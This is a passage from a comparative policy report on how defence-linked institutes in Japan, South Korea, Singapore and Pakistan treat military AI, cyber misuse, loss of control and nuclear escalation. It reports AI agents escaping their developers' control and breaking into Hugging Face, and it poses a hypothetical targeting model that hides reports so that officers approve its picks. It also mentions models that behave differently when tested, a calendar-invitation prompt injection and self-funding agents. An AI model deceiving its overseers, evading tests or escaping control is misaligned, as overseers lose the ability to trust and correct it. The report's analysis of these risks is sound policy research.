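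Two NIDS commentaries from spring 2026 deal with AI risk. Terauchi (2026), *ガザ攻撃における AI 意思決定支援システムの運用とその様相* ("AI decision-support systems in the Gaza attacks"), by the head of the institute's military strategy office, examines Israel's targeting software. Sasaki (2026), *高度なサイバー攻撃キャンペーンにおける AI悪用によるスケール化のインパクトと対策* ("How AI misuse scales up advanced cyber attacks"), published two weeks earlier, warns about state-backed hackers. Sasaki is a cyber security specialist whose main job is at JPCERT/CC, which coordinates responses to cyber attacks in Japan. Both commentaries carry a disclaimer that they do not represent the institute's views.

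The Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA) is closer to the foreign ministry. Former prime minister Shigeru Yoshida founded it in 1959. JIIA research fellow Umi Ariga wrote about rules for military AI in March (Ariga 2026, *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart*).

The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA) does policy research for South Korea's defence ministry. It also writes for Washington, and says the readers of its English newsletter include members and staff of the US Congress. Jaehyuck Park, a serving officer in KIDA's defence AI policy office, wrote its Korean-language analysis of the war in Iran (Park 2026, *미국-이란 전쟁 분석*, "Analysis of the US–Iran war").

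South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy, which shares its initials with the Israeli INSS, has ties to the country's intelligence service. Its researcher Yoon wrote about AI and national security in another institute's magazine (Yoon 2024, *인공지능과 국가안보*). Web searches found no newer text on AI by the institute's staff. Yoon's article came out two years before Mythos, so it is weak evidence of the institute's current views.

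| Text | Harm | Cause | Whom the author wants to protect | Remedy | Author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariga | Unsafe military AI, and allies' dependence on American systems | Haste in Washington and slow diplomacy | Allied forces and the credibility of international rules | Shared standards for testing and data | JIIA staff |
| Terauchi | Civilian deaths after hurried checks | Too many targets, and officers who trust the software | Civilians | Real human decisions, training and international norms | NIDS staff |
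| Sasaki | Many more advanced cyber attacks | State hackers who use commercial models | Organisations under attack | Better incident reporting and information sharing | NIDS researcher with an outside main job |
| Park | Loss of AI in wartime, attack by North Korea and civilian deaths | Foreign suppliers, and Korea's slow command system | South Korea and its forces, and civilians | Faster command, domestic AI and a military AI law | KIDA staff, serving officer |
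| Yoon | Arms competition and loss of access to key technology | Rivalry between states | The state | Technological sovereignty and influence over global rules | Staff, writing elsewhere |

### The officer who only approves

Terauchi describes four Israeli programs that together cover most of the work of planning an air strike. Gospel picks out buildings, and Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to Hamas. Where's Daddy alerts officers when a marked person comes home, and Fire Factory drafts the plan of attack. A former legal adviser to the Israeli army told Time magazine that about 20 intelligence officers used to need about 250 days to gather 200 to 250 targets, and that AI could now do it in a week.

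Lavender reportedly recommended at least 37,000 targets in the first six weeks of the war. Officers spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm the person's sex. At that pace, one officer working five hours a day could have approved the entire list in those six weeks.

Terauchi concludes that officers who used to choose targets now approve them, and that the number of recommendations encourages automation bias, the habit of accepting what a machine suggests. Terauchi thinks the slowness of the old procedure partly protected civilians. The evidence comes from the press, human rights groups and other researchers, including RUSI, and Terauchi admits that some of the analysis is inference. The Israeli army says that commanders always make the final decision and that lawyers review targets. Terauchi doubts that such fast reviews can be meaningful, but declines to judge whether the strikes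 were lawful.

Terauchi does not propose a ban, but wants people to be the real decision makers and to be able to understand the reasons for a recommendation and how uncertain it is. Terauchi also wants armies to train them to resist automation bias and to make clear who is responsible. Under those conditions, Terauchi thinks AI could even reduce civilian deaths. In August, NIDS published a further warning that software trained mainly on data about combat units and physical damage may overlook how civilians flee or look for food, and may mistake unusual behaviour for hostile behaviour.

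Another group of advisers to the same ministry welcomes the change that worries Terauchi. In April, the Defense Science and Technology Board (2026) wrote in *AI技術進化に伴う安全保障環境の変化について* ("How advances in AI change the security environment") that it expected AI to propose options at the top of government while people concentrated on approving them. The board recommended more long-term investment in AI for every step from observation to action. Its report is not official policy either. The board assumes that a person who approves is still in charge, which Terauchi's account of Gaza gives good reason to doubt.

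Park cites the same 20-second checks and reports that Israel accepted an error rate of 10%, which Park interprets as a deliberate sacrifice of accuracy for speed. Park wants South Korea to write guidelines that fix the acceptable error rate in advance, define how much authority AI may have over decisions to kill, and require protection for civilians. An error rate alone would be a weak limit, though, because the number of mistakes grows with the number of recommendations. If a tenth of 37,000 recommendations were wrong, the software marked 3,700 people by mistake. A guideline would also need to limit how many targets an officer may approve in a day.

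### Why both countries want AI sooner

The Japanese and South Korean armed forces are both running short of people. The Japanese Ministry of Defense's basic policy on AI, *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (2024), describes AI as one technology that could help as the population shrinks and ages. The journal article *Strategies for Constructing, Connecting, and Securing Battlefield Data* (2026) cites the falling birth rate as one reason for the South Korean army's plans. The shortage is a strong argument for using AI in maintenance, logistics and surveillance, but a weaker one for using it in targeting, because an army short of officers will also be short of people with time to check each recommendation.

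The alliance with the United States adds to the pressure. Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026) reports that in September, after analysing the war with Iran, the Japanese defence ministry said its forces must not fall behind the speed of American decision-making. That conclusion will inform new versions of Japan's three main security documents, due by the end of the year. Park makes the same case for South Korea, arguing that joint operations will slow down if American commanders decide within minutes and Korean ones still work by hand.

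North Korea's weapons are the more immediate reason in Seoul. Park reports that the United States and Israel struck about 1,000 Iranian targets in the first 24 hours and killed Iran's supreme leader, yet the war reached a stalemate. Iran had already given local units authority to keep fighting alone. It also sent swarms of drones costing as little as US$20,000 each, which could use up interceptors costing US$12 million each. Park expects Pyongyang to learn from both methods.

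This evidence supports only part of Park's advice. Park recommends cheap drones and lasers, which would address the cost problem. But Park's first priority is a faster Korean version of the American command network, even though Park says American speed did not win the war. As in Israel, the case for speed is stronger in missile defence.

Progress has been slower than these authors want. In *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, Choi (2026) blames staffing for the delays in South Korea. Another report, by the Defense Science and Technology Board (2026), notes that Japan began work on joint command software with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries only in fiscal 2024 and has little experience of using such systems in the field.

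### Ariga's two camps and the allies between them

Ariga explains why proposals like Terauchi's have so little effect on the armies that use AI most. One camp wants to field AI quickly and learn from using it, while the other wants legal review, safeguards and agreed norms before anyone adopts it. Ariga doesn't think the aims are incompatible, but the camps work in different institutions. Defence ministries measure progress in weeks and by how many tools reach the troops, while diplomats at the UN and the summits on responsible military AI work over years and look for compliance and accountability.

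The American defence department's 2026 strategy is the clearest example of the fast camp. It orders the department to field frontier models within 30 days of their public release. To fight alongside American forces, allies need compatible systems, which tie them to American software updates and testing rules. Ariga compares this dependence to that of the F-35 fighter's European operators, who fear that Washington could ground the aircraft by withholding updates. An ally might also use AI that never passed the safeguards its own diplomats call for.

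Ariga thinks the dependence is mutual. Under Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies for AI and chips, the United States relies on partners such as South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which design or make chips or build the machines that make them. Ariga suggests that these countries use that position to agree on common requirements for testing, audits and incident reports. They could then limit access to shared computing, supply chains and joint projects to those who meet the requirements. They could also set common rules for data, train together and bring AI companies into talks on safeguards.

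This is more leverage than India has, because nobody can build the most capable models without advanced chips. But using it would be risky, because Tokyo and Seoul would be threatening to withhold parts from the country that helps defend them against China and North Korea, and Washington could withhold software or military support in return. Common requirements for the partners' own purchases are the more realistic part of the plan because they would need no threat. Ariga aims the requirements at military systems, although the same chips also train general-purpose models.

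### Control of a weapon and control of a model

Human control over a weapon means that a person decides whether to use force, while control over a general-purpose model means that the model does what its developers and users intend and that they can stop or correct it when it does not. A landmine kills without a human decision, but it has no aims and cannot deceive anyone. OpenAI's agents escaped their developers' control and broke into Hugging Face, and no weapon was involved.

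Both problems could occur in the same command system. Suppose Japan adopts a general-purpose model to summarise intelligence and rank targets, and the ministry follows all of Terauchi's advice. An officer spends an hour on each target and can reject any of them. But during training, the model scored higher when officers accepted its recommendations, so it learned to leave out reports that would make them hesitate. The officer thinks carefully and decides freely, but relies on a file the model has edited. Asking the model to explain itself would help only if its explanations were honest.

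The rule giving humans more time to decide protects against Terauchi's danger but would not solve this one. Someone would have to test the model for deception before the army bought it and keep comparing its summaries with the original reports.

The authors discussed here mention issues related to this danger but do not examine it. Ariga quotes the American strategy's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but treats it as an example of haste. Alignment concerns whether models do what people intend, and an ally that links its command system to the American one would share the risk. Ariga also describes the military AI race as one "to see who loses control first", in a passage about rapid deployment and missing legal guardrails. Ariga mentions loss of human control over nuclear weapons as well.

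Park treats "control" as a question of ownership. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons, the American government told agencies to phase out Anthropic's products. Palantir's chief executive then said that nobody could replace Claude overnight in the targeting system his company supplies, so it kept running during the war with Iran. Park concludes that a private company's board can now hold an effective veto over military operations, and wants contracts to specify who has operational control of a model. A Korean model would remove the foreign veto but could still mislead its users.

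Some Japanese authors treat greater autonomy mainly as an advantage. *Physical AIと自律兵器* ("Physical AI and autonomous weapons"), by the NIDS researcher Kiyooka, describes robots that could keep making decisions when jamming cuts their link to headquarters. *ＡＩの超長期的な取組の方向性* ("Directions for very long-term work on AI"), a 2025 research summary by the Japanese army's training and research command, lists general AI and superintelligence among future types of AI. The summary, which gives its writers' personal views, calls for early research to secure a Japanese edge even though Japan has fewer people and less money than the United States and China.

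Sasaki discusses general-purpose models directly as tools for hackers. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations. People chose the targets and approved important steps, while Claude did most of the work. Sasaki argues that breaking into networks was already easy to automate, because many organisations use the same equipment. Moving around inside a network used to require scarce experts, because every network is different. If AI can also do this, states can run many more campaigns at once.

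Sasaki's remedies would also limit the damage from agents that escape on their own, as OpenAI's did two months later, because a company has to detect an intruder and warn others whether or not a person sent it. From October 2026, Japanese law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents, and Sasaki fears that officials will receive more reports than they can read.

Ariga, Terauchi, Sasaki and Park do not discuss a model acting on its own, partly because they all published before the July break-in. But Chadha had already discussed this in India.

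### Safety institutes and defence ministries

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which comes under the economy ministry. Its director, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurance industry. Her 2025 presentation, *生成AIの社会的影響について* ("On the social impact of generative AI"), lists her other public roles, all of them civilian, including posts with the Cabinet Office, the Digital Agency and the privacy regulator. This is limited evidence that the institute has no defence role, since it could work with the defence ministry without its director holding a defence post. Sasaki used Britain's AI Security Institute as the source for an official evaluation of Mythos.

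Japan's defence ministry writes its own AI rules, and after the 2024 policy it issued a guideline on responsible AI in the research and development of defence equipment (Yamaguchi, 2026). The Defense Science and Technology Board says Japan designed its 2025 guidelines to be consistent with the international talks on autonomous weapons, so they start from the question of who controls a weapon. The government is now considering Japanese-made AI for the forces' command system, partly for the sake of sovereignty (Jiji Press, *Japan Mulls Use of Domestic AI in SDF Command System*, 2026).

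South Korea hosted the 2024 AI summit and opened its safety institute that November, inside a public electronics research institute. Parliament passed a general AI law the following month, and it took effect in January 2026. CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges* presents the institute and the law as part of a national effort to promote AI and make it safer. But the law exempts AI used only for defence or national security, and Choi reports that the government plans a separate act for defence AI.

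The South Korean government's AI action plan (2026), *대한민국 인공지능행동계획*, lists defence as one of 12 strategic areas, along with others such as talent, regulation and culture. None of the 12 headings mentions safety. The Ministry of National Defense takes its AI tasks from this plan, and has discussed how crewed and uncrewed systems can fight together and how companies can get more access to military data.

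Fear of hacking has brought South Korea's civilian and military sides together. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the security panel of the National AI Strategy Committee held an emergency review, according to Digital Today. In May, the presidential National Security Office called in the science, defence and foreign ministries and the intelligence service, and the government planned a joint team to share information on software flaws, Asia Business Daily reports. A science ministry official also used the occasion to argue for Korean models, according to Digital Today. That month, the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers loss of control as well as misuse, was presented at an event in Seoul. Britain's AI Security Institute and an economic research institute organised the event and the British embassy hosted it, according to KDI's *'2026 International AI Safety Report' Presentation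 and Discussion Event Held* (2026).

A general-purpose model inside a command system could therefore be covered by neither civilian nor military rules. Civilian institutes study such models, but the armed forces decide what to buy, and the military guidelines concentrate on weapons. Park wants South Korea's contracts with AI companies to cover terms of use, ownership of data and guaranteed service in wartime. The contracts could also require the safety institute to test the model for deception before commanders rely on it, but Park does not ask for this.

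## Singapore: a government that hosts safety research and an institute that writes about resilience

In May 2026 the Singaporean government gathered more than 100 people from 13 countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research, including how people might lose control of AI. The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a security institute in Singapore, has published commentaries about dependence on foreign technology, insecure software, lost jobs and hurried military decisions, but they seldom mention AI that people cannot stop.

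### An institute for officers in a small state

RSIS is a graduate school and think tank at Nanyang Technological University. It grew out of the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies, which opened in 1996 and is now one of its five research centres. RSIS also runs regional programmes for senior military and national security officers. *Future Issues and Technology 2025* (2025), a review of one RSIS research group's year, describes the school's work with national agencies on policy research. Benjamin Ang heads both that group, which covers AI, and the Centre of Excellence for National Security, another of the five centres. RSIS's origin, teaching and readership make it defence-linked, though its authors write in their own names.

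Singapore calls itself a small state and launched an *AI Playbook for Small States* with Rwanda, but this report counts it as a middle power because of its financial and diplomatic weight. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in May that Singapore "will not, and cannot, try to outspend the world's biggest spenders on AI", according to GovInsider's *In a two-horse AI race, not hitching a ride*. Singapore also belongs in the comparison because it has brought American and Chinese scientists together on the dangers of AI, and Greminger wants governments to do the same.

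### Dependence, insecure software and lost jobs

In RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), the doctoral student Pong Soon Wu describes the danger as dependence, which lets larger powers coerce smaller ones. Pong's main remedy is for small states to make themselves indispensable. Singapore has more than 70 data centres and 25 undersea cables, and it hosts Google and Amazon alongside Alibaba and Huawei, so a power that tried to punish Singapore would also hurt its own companies.

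Pong quotes a developer in the region who asked, "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?" Eleven months later the American government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's strongest models. The order covered even foreigners living in the United States, as GovInsider reports, so having data centres in Singapore was no protection. Being a hub discourages a great power from singling Singapore out, but it helps much less when that power cuts off all foreigners at once.

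Two other commentaries deal with cyber security. In RSIS's *Who's Accountable When AI Agents Go Rogue?* (2025), Asha Hemrajani, a senior fellow, and Ian Monteiro, who runs a conference company, mostly discuss agents that an attacker has hijacked, although the title suggests loss of control. In their main example, researchers hid instructions in a calendar invitation, and the AI assistant that read it made lights flicker, opened shutters and accessed files without the user's consent. Hemrajani and Monteiro want organisations to limit what each agent can reach, keep its actions traceable and match oversight to its degree of autonomy. They also mention AI systems that behaved unexpectedly, but there they focus on who should be held responsible.

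Keerthi (2026), in *Why Singapore's AI Push Needs a Cyber Layer*, worries about software that nobody has checked. Government grants encourage small firms to build applications with AI, and the people building them often cannot read the code it writes. In a test of more than 100 models, 45% of the code contained known weaknesses. Fewer than 900 of Singapore's roughly 357,000 small and medium-sized firms have earned a basic security certificate. Keerthi proposes reserving at least 10% of grant money for security, which would be at least S$15 million of a S$150 million programme that gives firms AI tools.

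Keerthi was deputy chief executive of Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and now sells security services to small businesses, so his company could gain from the rule. The argument is still sound, because a weak supplier endangers its customers. In 2025 an attack on one printing company exposed the data of more than 11,000 customers of two banks.

The commentary appeared on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but does not mention the incident. Keerthi's remedy, like CERT-In's advice in India, would limit the damage such agents do but would not stop another from escaping.

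Some RSIS staff distrust dramatic claims about AI. *Governing AI Beyond the Hype* (Enriquez, 2026), published two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, endorses the view that "hype or doom narratives" do not help people decide how to use AI for social benefit. It places AI's social good "somewhere in between" and asks policymakers to look at lost jobs, energy use and public anxiety. Enriquez is right that technology companies should not alone define the benefits and losses. But taking a position between two predictions is not evidence that both are wrong, and many of the people who warn about loss of control do not work for AI companies.

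Trajano and a co-author address superintelligence by name in *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone*, an article for the Lowy Institute. They ask whether society would be better off if everyone had access to it, and who in Southeast Asia would benefit or bear the risks. These questions matter only if the people who have superintelligence can direct it.

RSIS's military commentaries are mostly about speed. Raska (2025), in *Will AI-Driven "Super-OODA Loops" Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?*, expects AI to make decisions faster than people can, which promises an advantage and raises ethical problems. RSIS's *Will AI Enhance Decision-Making in the Use of Nuclear Weapons?* (2025) concludes that AI is too opaque and error-prone for such decisions. Phua (2026), who was about to start a master's degree at RSIS, warns that AI may raise an alarm before commanders understand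 what it means. Phua wants to preserve chances to reconsider before a commitment becomes hard to undo, without slowing the warning systems. The danger here is escalation, which could happen even if the machines work as intended.

### The nearest counterexample

One RSIS commentary does discuss how people could stop an AI system. Trajano and Cayabyab (2026), in *Why Agentic AI Social Networks are a Southeast Asian Concern*, discuss Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Meta bought. Most of their examples involve misuse, such as automated fraud, disinformation in several languages and a data breach that exposed 1.5 million keys and identities. Near the end they suggest that researchers from different regions test how agents deceive and how people can override them before unintended actions "escalate beyond human control". Both authors are on RSIS's staff, so this passage is better evidence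 of thinking inside the institute than a guest's warning would be, but it is only a few lines long.

RSIS published 148 commentaries between 1 January and 9 July 2026, and its Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies published 78 papers. None of their titles mentions loss of control or superintelligence, though several concern autonomous weapons, AI in nuclear systems and sexual images made with AI. Titles are a crude test, since Trajano and Cayabyab's does not reveal their remark about human control. The period also ends a week before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so these titles cannot show whether the incident changed RSIS's priorities as it did ASPI's. They do suggest that loss of control was a marginal subject at RSIS before the disclosure.

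### How scientists agreed on the Singapore Consensus

The government's own meeting gave the subject much more attention. Teo opened the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety on 18 May and called hosting it an honour (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). Most of the secretariat came from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the state body that regulates telecoms and media. The rest came from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

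*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July, sets out what researchers should work on first. Casper and Mindermann (2026) were two of its three lead writers. Its 14-member steering committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and scientists from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes.

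The *Singapore Consensus* began as a draft based on the *International AI Safety Report* and other research agendas. The writers sent it to the committee and all the participants, then revised it over several rounds of written and in-person comments. "Consensus" here means broad agreement among people speaking for themselves, and it does not bind their employers or governments.

The writers also made agreement easier by leaving out policy, because rivals can agree on which questions scientists should study without agreeing on what companies must stop doing. Casper and Mindermann compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information while competing for sales. The agreement is an achievement, since many of the contributors work for competing companies, but it falls far short of the agreements that Greminger and CIGI want.

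### Measuring the risk of losing control

For Casper and Mindermann, loss of control means that people have "no clear path to regaining control". They divide the assessment into two parts:

- **Capabilities** are what a system could do to undermine control. They include evading oversight, persuading people, obtaining money or computing power, carrying out cyber attacks and doing AI research.
- **Propensities** are how often, and why, a system uses those abilities.

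A model that could copy itself but never tries is a different problem from one that often tries and fails. Researchers can test for early signs of both in controlled settings, for example by checking whether a model can replicate itself or resists being shut down. The results depend on the model, its tools, the task and the budget, so testers need to report all four.

Casper and Mindermann say that assessing this risk is more a matter of prediction than an empirical science, and judge that current systems are not capable enough to cause a full loss of control. They also warn that some models now recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. The company Apollo Research concluded that its tests of one Claude model could not give reliable evidence of alignment, because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

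OpenAI designed its July test to measure a capability, hacking, and the test revealed a dangerous propensity only by accident. The result shows why both halves of the assessment matter.

The Consensus also cites Moltbook as evidence that agents can already pursue goals with a high degree of independence. Some agents have earned cryptocurrency to pay for their own running costs. Casper and Mindermann report credible fears among scientists that AI systems could soon behave like an invasive species on the internet. They add that people might cause this deliberately by releasing such agents. Trajano and Cayabyab looked at Moltbook two months earlier and saw mainly fraud, disinformation and weak regulation.

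Both literatures are interested in resilience. RSIS staff study how public trust and social cohesion can help Singapore withstand AI's effects, and Keerthi wants small firms to be able to withstand attacks. The 2026 Consensus made societal resilience a fourth area of research because preventive measures had failed to stop a growing number of incidents. Resilience works well against fraud, software flaws and many other kinds of misuse, because people can repair the damage and learn from it, but it works poorly against loss of control as Casper and Mindermann define it, since a society cannot recover from something it has no way to reverse. Resilience helps with loss of control mainly in the early stages, while people can still find and stop an escaped agent.

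### Defence officials at the Shangri-La Dialogue

The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, runs the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence meeting in Singapore. At a 2026 panel on strategic stability, senior military officials from Pakistan, the Netherlands and China warned that AI was speeding up battlefield decisions so much that people could not assess a situation in time to act rationally, according to The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*. The war in Ukraine and the conflict between the United States and Iran served as examples.

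The headline presents AI as the dominant threat at the whole summit, but the article's evidence comes from one panel. A single report by a technology news site is also weak evidence of what defence ministries believe. RSIS published four commentaries on the Dialogue in June, and none has AI in its title.

Still, the officials' warning resembles those of Phua and of Terauchi in Japan. The scientists who met in the same city that spring also worried about machines that work against their operators.

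### Who speaks for Singapore on AI safety

The Consensus lists no contributor as belonging to RSIS or to a defence ministry, although several come from RSIS's own university. In February, Teo spoke for Singapore on a panel of digital ministers and officials (Teo, 2026, *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*). Even the state's Cyber Security Agency has worked directly with safety researchers, writing *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) with FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that studies AI safety.

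Where a digital ministry leads in this way, the security institute may not be the source of the state's position. Someone who read only RSIS would conclude that Singapore pays little attention to loss of control. The state seems to influence the institute instead, since Pong's commentary uses the 2025 edition of the Consensus as an example of how a small state shapes international rules. However, the evidence covers only public work, and RSIS staff could be advising agencies privately. Ang also holds a post at AI Singapore, a national AI programme.

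The Consensus is not government policy either. Singapore has paid for a discussion of which research is needed, but has not endorsed a ban like the one Browne wants. Its interest is partly commercial. Teo has spoken of creating an environment of trust in which organisations deploy AI responsibly, and Casper and Mindermann argue that doubts about safety are holding back adoption. According to an opinion article in The Straits Times, the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in August that Singapore would not embrace AI agents blindly. The article said people were "not talking nearly enough" about OpenAI's runaway agents.

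Some RSIS staff have called for stricter AI regulation than the government has adopted. Ang and Trajano argue in the school's 2025 review that Southeast Asia needs binding AI rules because the risks are growing. No country in the region had a dedicated AI law when they wrote. They suggest that Singapore could be the region's benchmark, though its framework for AI agents is voluntary.

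## Pakistan: catastrophe as nuclear escalation

Strategists in Islamabad write readily about catastrophe, by which they mean nuclear war with India. They argue that AI makes this war more likely because it could help India find Pakistan's weapons and would leave leaders on both sides less time to think. They rarely discuss general-purpose AI that people cannot control. Four days of fighting in May 2025 gave them new evidence, which supports some steps of their argument much better than others.

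### Three institutes in Islamabad

The Center for International Strategic Studies (CISS) has the clearest ties to the state. According to CISS, its founding director, Ali Sarwar Naqvi, was a diplomat for 36 years and then advised the chairman of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission. Dawn's *Adaptive deterrence urged to counter India's hostile posture* reports that speakers at a CISS book launch in May 2026 included advisers to the National Command Authority, which controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and to the Strategic Plans Division, which manages them.

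The Institute of Strategic Studies Islamabad (ISSI) has a centre for arms control and disarmament. The Strategic Vision Institute (SVI) calls itself non-partisan. Its executive director, Naeem Salik, spoke at a CISS conference on nuclear deterrence in 2025, so agreement between SVI and CISS is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected institutes would be.

General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, gave the keynote address at that conference on 22 April 2025. The published proceedings misprint the year as 2024, but Radio Pakistan's *Int'l conference on 'Nuclear Deterrence' hosted in Islamabad* (2025) confirms the date. That day, attackers killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India launched missiles across the border.

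### How AI could weaken deterrence

Deterrence means persuading an adversary that attacking would do it more harm than good. Between nuclear powers, this works only if the adversary expects retaliation even after striking first. A state whose forces can survive a first strike and retaliate has a second-strike capability.

Pakistan has about 170 warheads, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025). India has a similar number but much stronger conventional forces. Pakistan carries its land-based missiles on trucks, so that India cannot be sure where they are.

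CISS (2025) published the conference speeches as *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Emerging Technologies*. Together they contain most of the argument:

1. Better surveillance exposes hidden weapons. Mirza said it was eroding the secrecy around nuclear forces and undermining confidence in a second strike. Salik added that drones, small satellites and underwater vehicles could also expose submarines.
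2. Accurate missiles can destroy what surveillance finds. Salik thinks a government might use fast conventional missiles early in a crisis, because they do not carry the stigma of nuclear weapons.
3. Warning time shrinks. AI sorts data and suggests targets quickly, so the side under attack may have only minutes to work out what is happening.
4. Leaders who expect to lose their weapons feel pressure to fire them first, which strategists call "use it or lose it".
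5. They may also delegate the decision to launch.

A leader who fears dying in the first minutes of a war can authorise field commanders to launch nuclear weapons without further orders, or give the decision to a machine. If commanders can launch, an enemy gains less by killing the leader, but more people can start a nuclear war, and they may know little about what is happening elsewhere. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions and suggest that automation could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

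Shanahan (2025) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons. That agreement does not cover India or Pakistan. An SVI researcher wrote in Global Village Space's *Rise of AI* that Pakistan "might never accord the decision-making role to AI", which is reassuring but not a government commitment.

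### A strike on the wrong headquarters

CISS's *Non-Nuclear Military AI and the Risk of Misperception for a Nuclear War* (2026) describes how AI could also lead to nuclear escalation without helping anyone find launchers. In its scenario, India launches a ground attack across the Kashmir border. An AI system that manages the battle recommends a strike on a Pakistani headquarters, without recognising that the building is closely connected to the country's nuclear communications. Pakistan concludes that India is trying to cut off its nuclear forces before a larger attack, and considers using short-range nuclear weapons.

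This scenario requires only a targeting error and a building that houses both conventional and nuclear forces. Salik told the conference that Pakistan often keeps the two in the same places, so such a building is realistic.

The author wants human approval of every strike, regular audits of military AI, direct lines between leaders, and limits on using AI near nuclear sites. The author also proposes that India and Pakistan tell each other how their systems work. India would be reluctant, because a rival who understands a targeting system can learn to fool it.

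Pakistan could carry out one of the proposals alone, by separating its nuclear command posts from its conventional ones. But Indian surveillance could identify a separate nuclear headquarters more easily. Pakistan therefore has to decide whether it is more worried about an accidental strike, which separation would make less likely, or a deliberate one, which it would make easier.

### What it would take to find the launchers

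To disarm Pakistan, India would have to photograph or otherwise detect the launchers, distinguish them from ordinary trucks and decoys, follow them as they moved, and hit nearly all of them at about the same time. AI can help most with the second task, because software can check far more images than people can, but it can only check images that a satellite or drone has taken.

If half an hour passes between images, a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would narrow the search, but India would need drones or satellites overhead almost continuously to track it.

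Small failure rates also add up. Suppose Pakistan has dispersed 50 launchers and India has a 95% chance of destroying each one. India would have about an 8% chance of destroying them all, and on average two or three would survive. Even at 99%, there would be a 40% chance that at least one survived. A participant at the CISS conference recalled that during the Cuban missile crisis President Kennedy rejected a first strike because two surviving missiles could have destroyed major American cities.

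This calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', but a hacked radio network or a leaked deployment plan could expose many at once. Launchers still in their garrisons when a crisis starts are also much easier to hit, so Pakistan would want to disperse them early. India might take that as preparation for an attack.

Pakistan's countermeasures include decoys, camouflage, tunnels, jamming, radio silence and attempts to fool the software. Salik argued that armies often develop countermeasures alongside new weapons, and that technology that works in demonstrations may fail in war. Another conference participant said such countermeasures were usually much cheaper. *Stability under Pressure* (Akhtar 2026) describes Pakistan's nuclear modernisation as aimed more at making its forces survivable than at enlarging them.

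Zafar Khan, who runs a think tank in Quetta, was the most sceptical of the Pakistani speakers. He noted that human commanders, ground troops, armour and artillery had decided the wars that enthusiasts for military AI cite. He thought AI might favour the defender but worried that it would tempt India to strike first. Outside Pakistan, Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, complains of "a great deal of hype" about the subject. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to find submarines and mobile launchers.

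Rendall and colleagues reply that the fear could be dangerous even if it were unjustified, because states that expect a first strike may be quick to launch their own weapons. Fear also affects how many weapons a state builds. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*, governments with small arsenals will struggle to decide how many launchers and decoys they need when they cannot tell how good the other side's software is.

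Overconfidence could have the same effect on the attacker. In CISS's *Artificial Intelligence, Deterrence and the Psychology of War* (2026), research officer Syed Ali Abbas argues that AI may make war look more predictable than it is. An Indian leader who saw "95%" on a screen might overlook the launchers that would survive. Abbas cites an experiment that gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 640 military intervention scenarios, 100 times each. The likelihood of victory and domestic support influenced the models' recommendations about twice as much as deaths, economic costs and foreign condemnation did. Abbas accepts that such simulations do not prove AI will cause escalation. They also test chatbots on written scenarios, which is not how an army would plan a strike on launchers.

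### The fighting of May 2025

In May 2025 India and Pakistan simultaneously attacked each other with armed drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving at a target. Humayun (2026), in *Looking Ahead*, calls it the first conflict in which the two countries did so. Indian forces also say they used AI, and Sareen, in *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia*, describes uses ranging from autonomous drones to predicting supply needs.

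Analysts disagree about how much the drones achieved. Ladwig (2026), in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor*, credits surveillance, decoys and loitering munitions with making India's precision strikes possible. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* finds that drones knocked out very few air-defence systems relative to the number launched. Both could be right, since a drone can help the next strike without destroying anything, by exposing a radar's position or using up a defender's missile.

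The fighting provides little evidence about whether AI can find mobile nuclear launchers. India's main targets included air bases, and striking a base at a known location is much easier than tracking a moving launcher.

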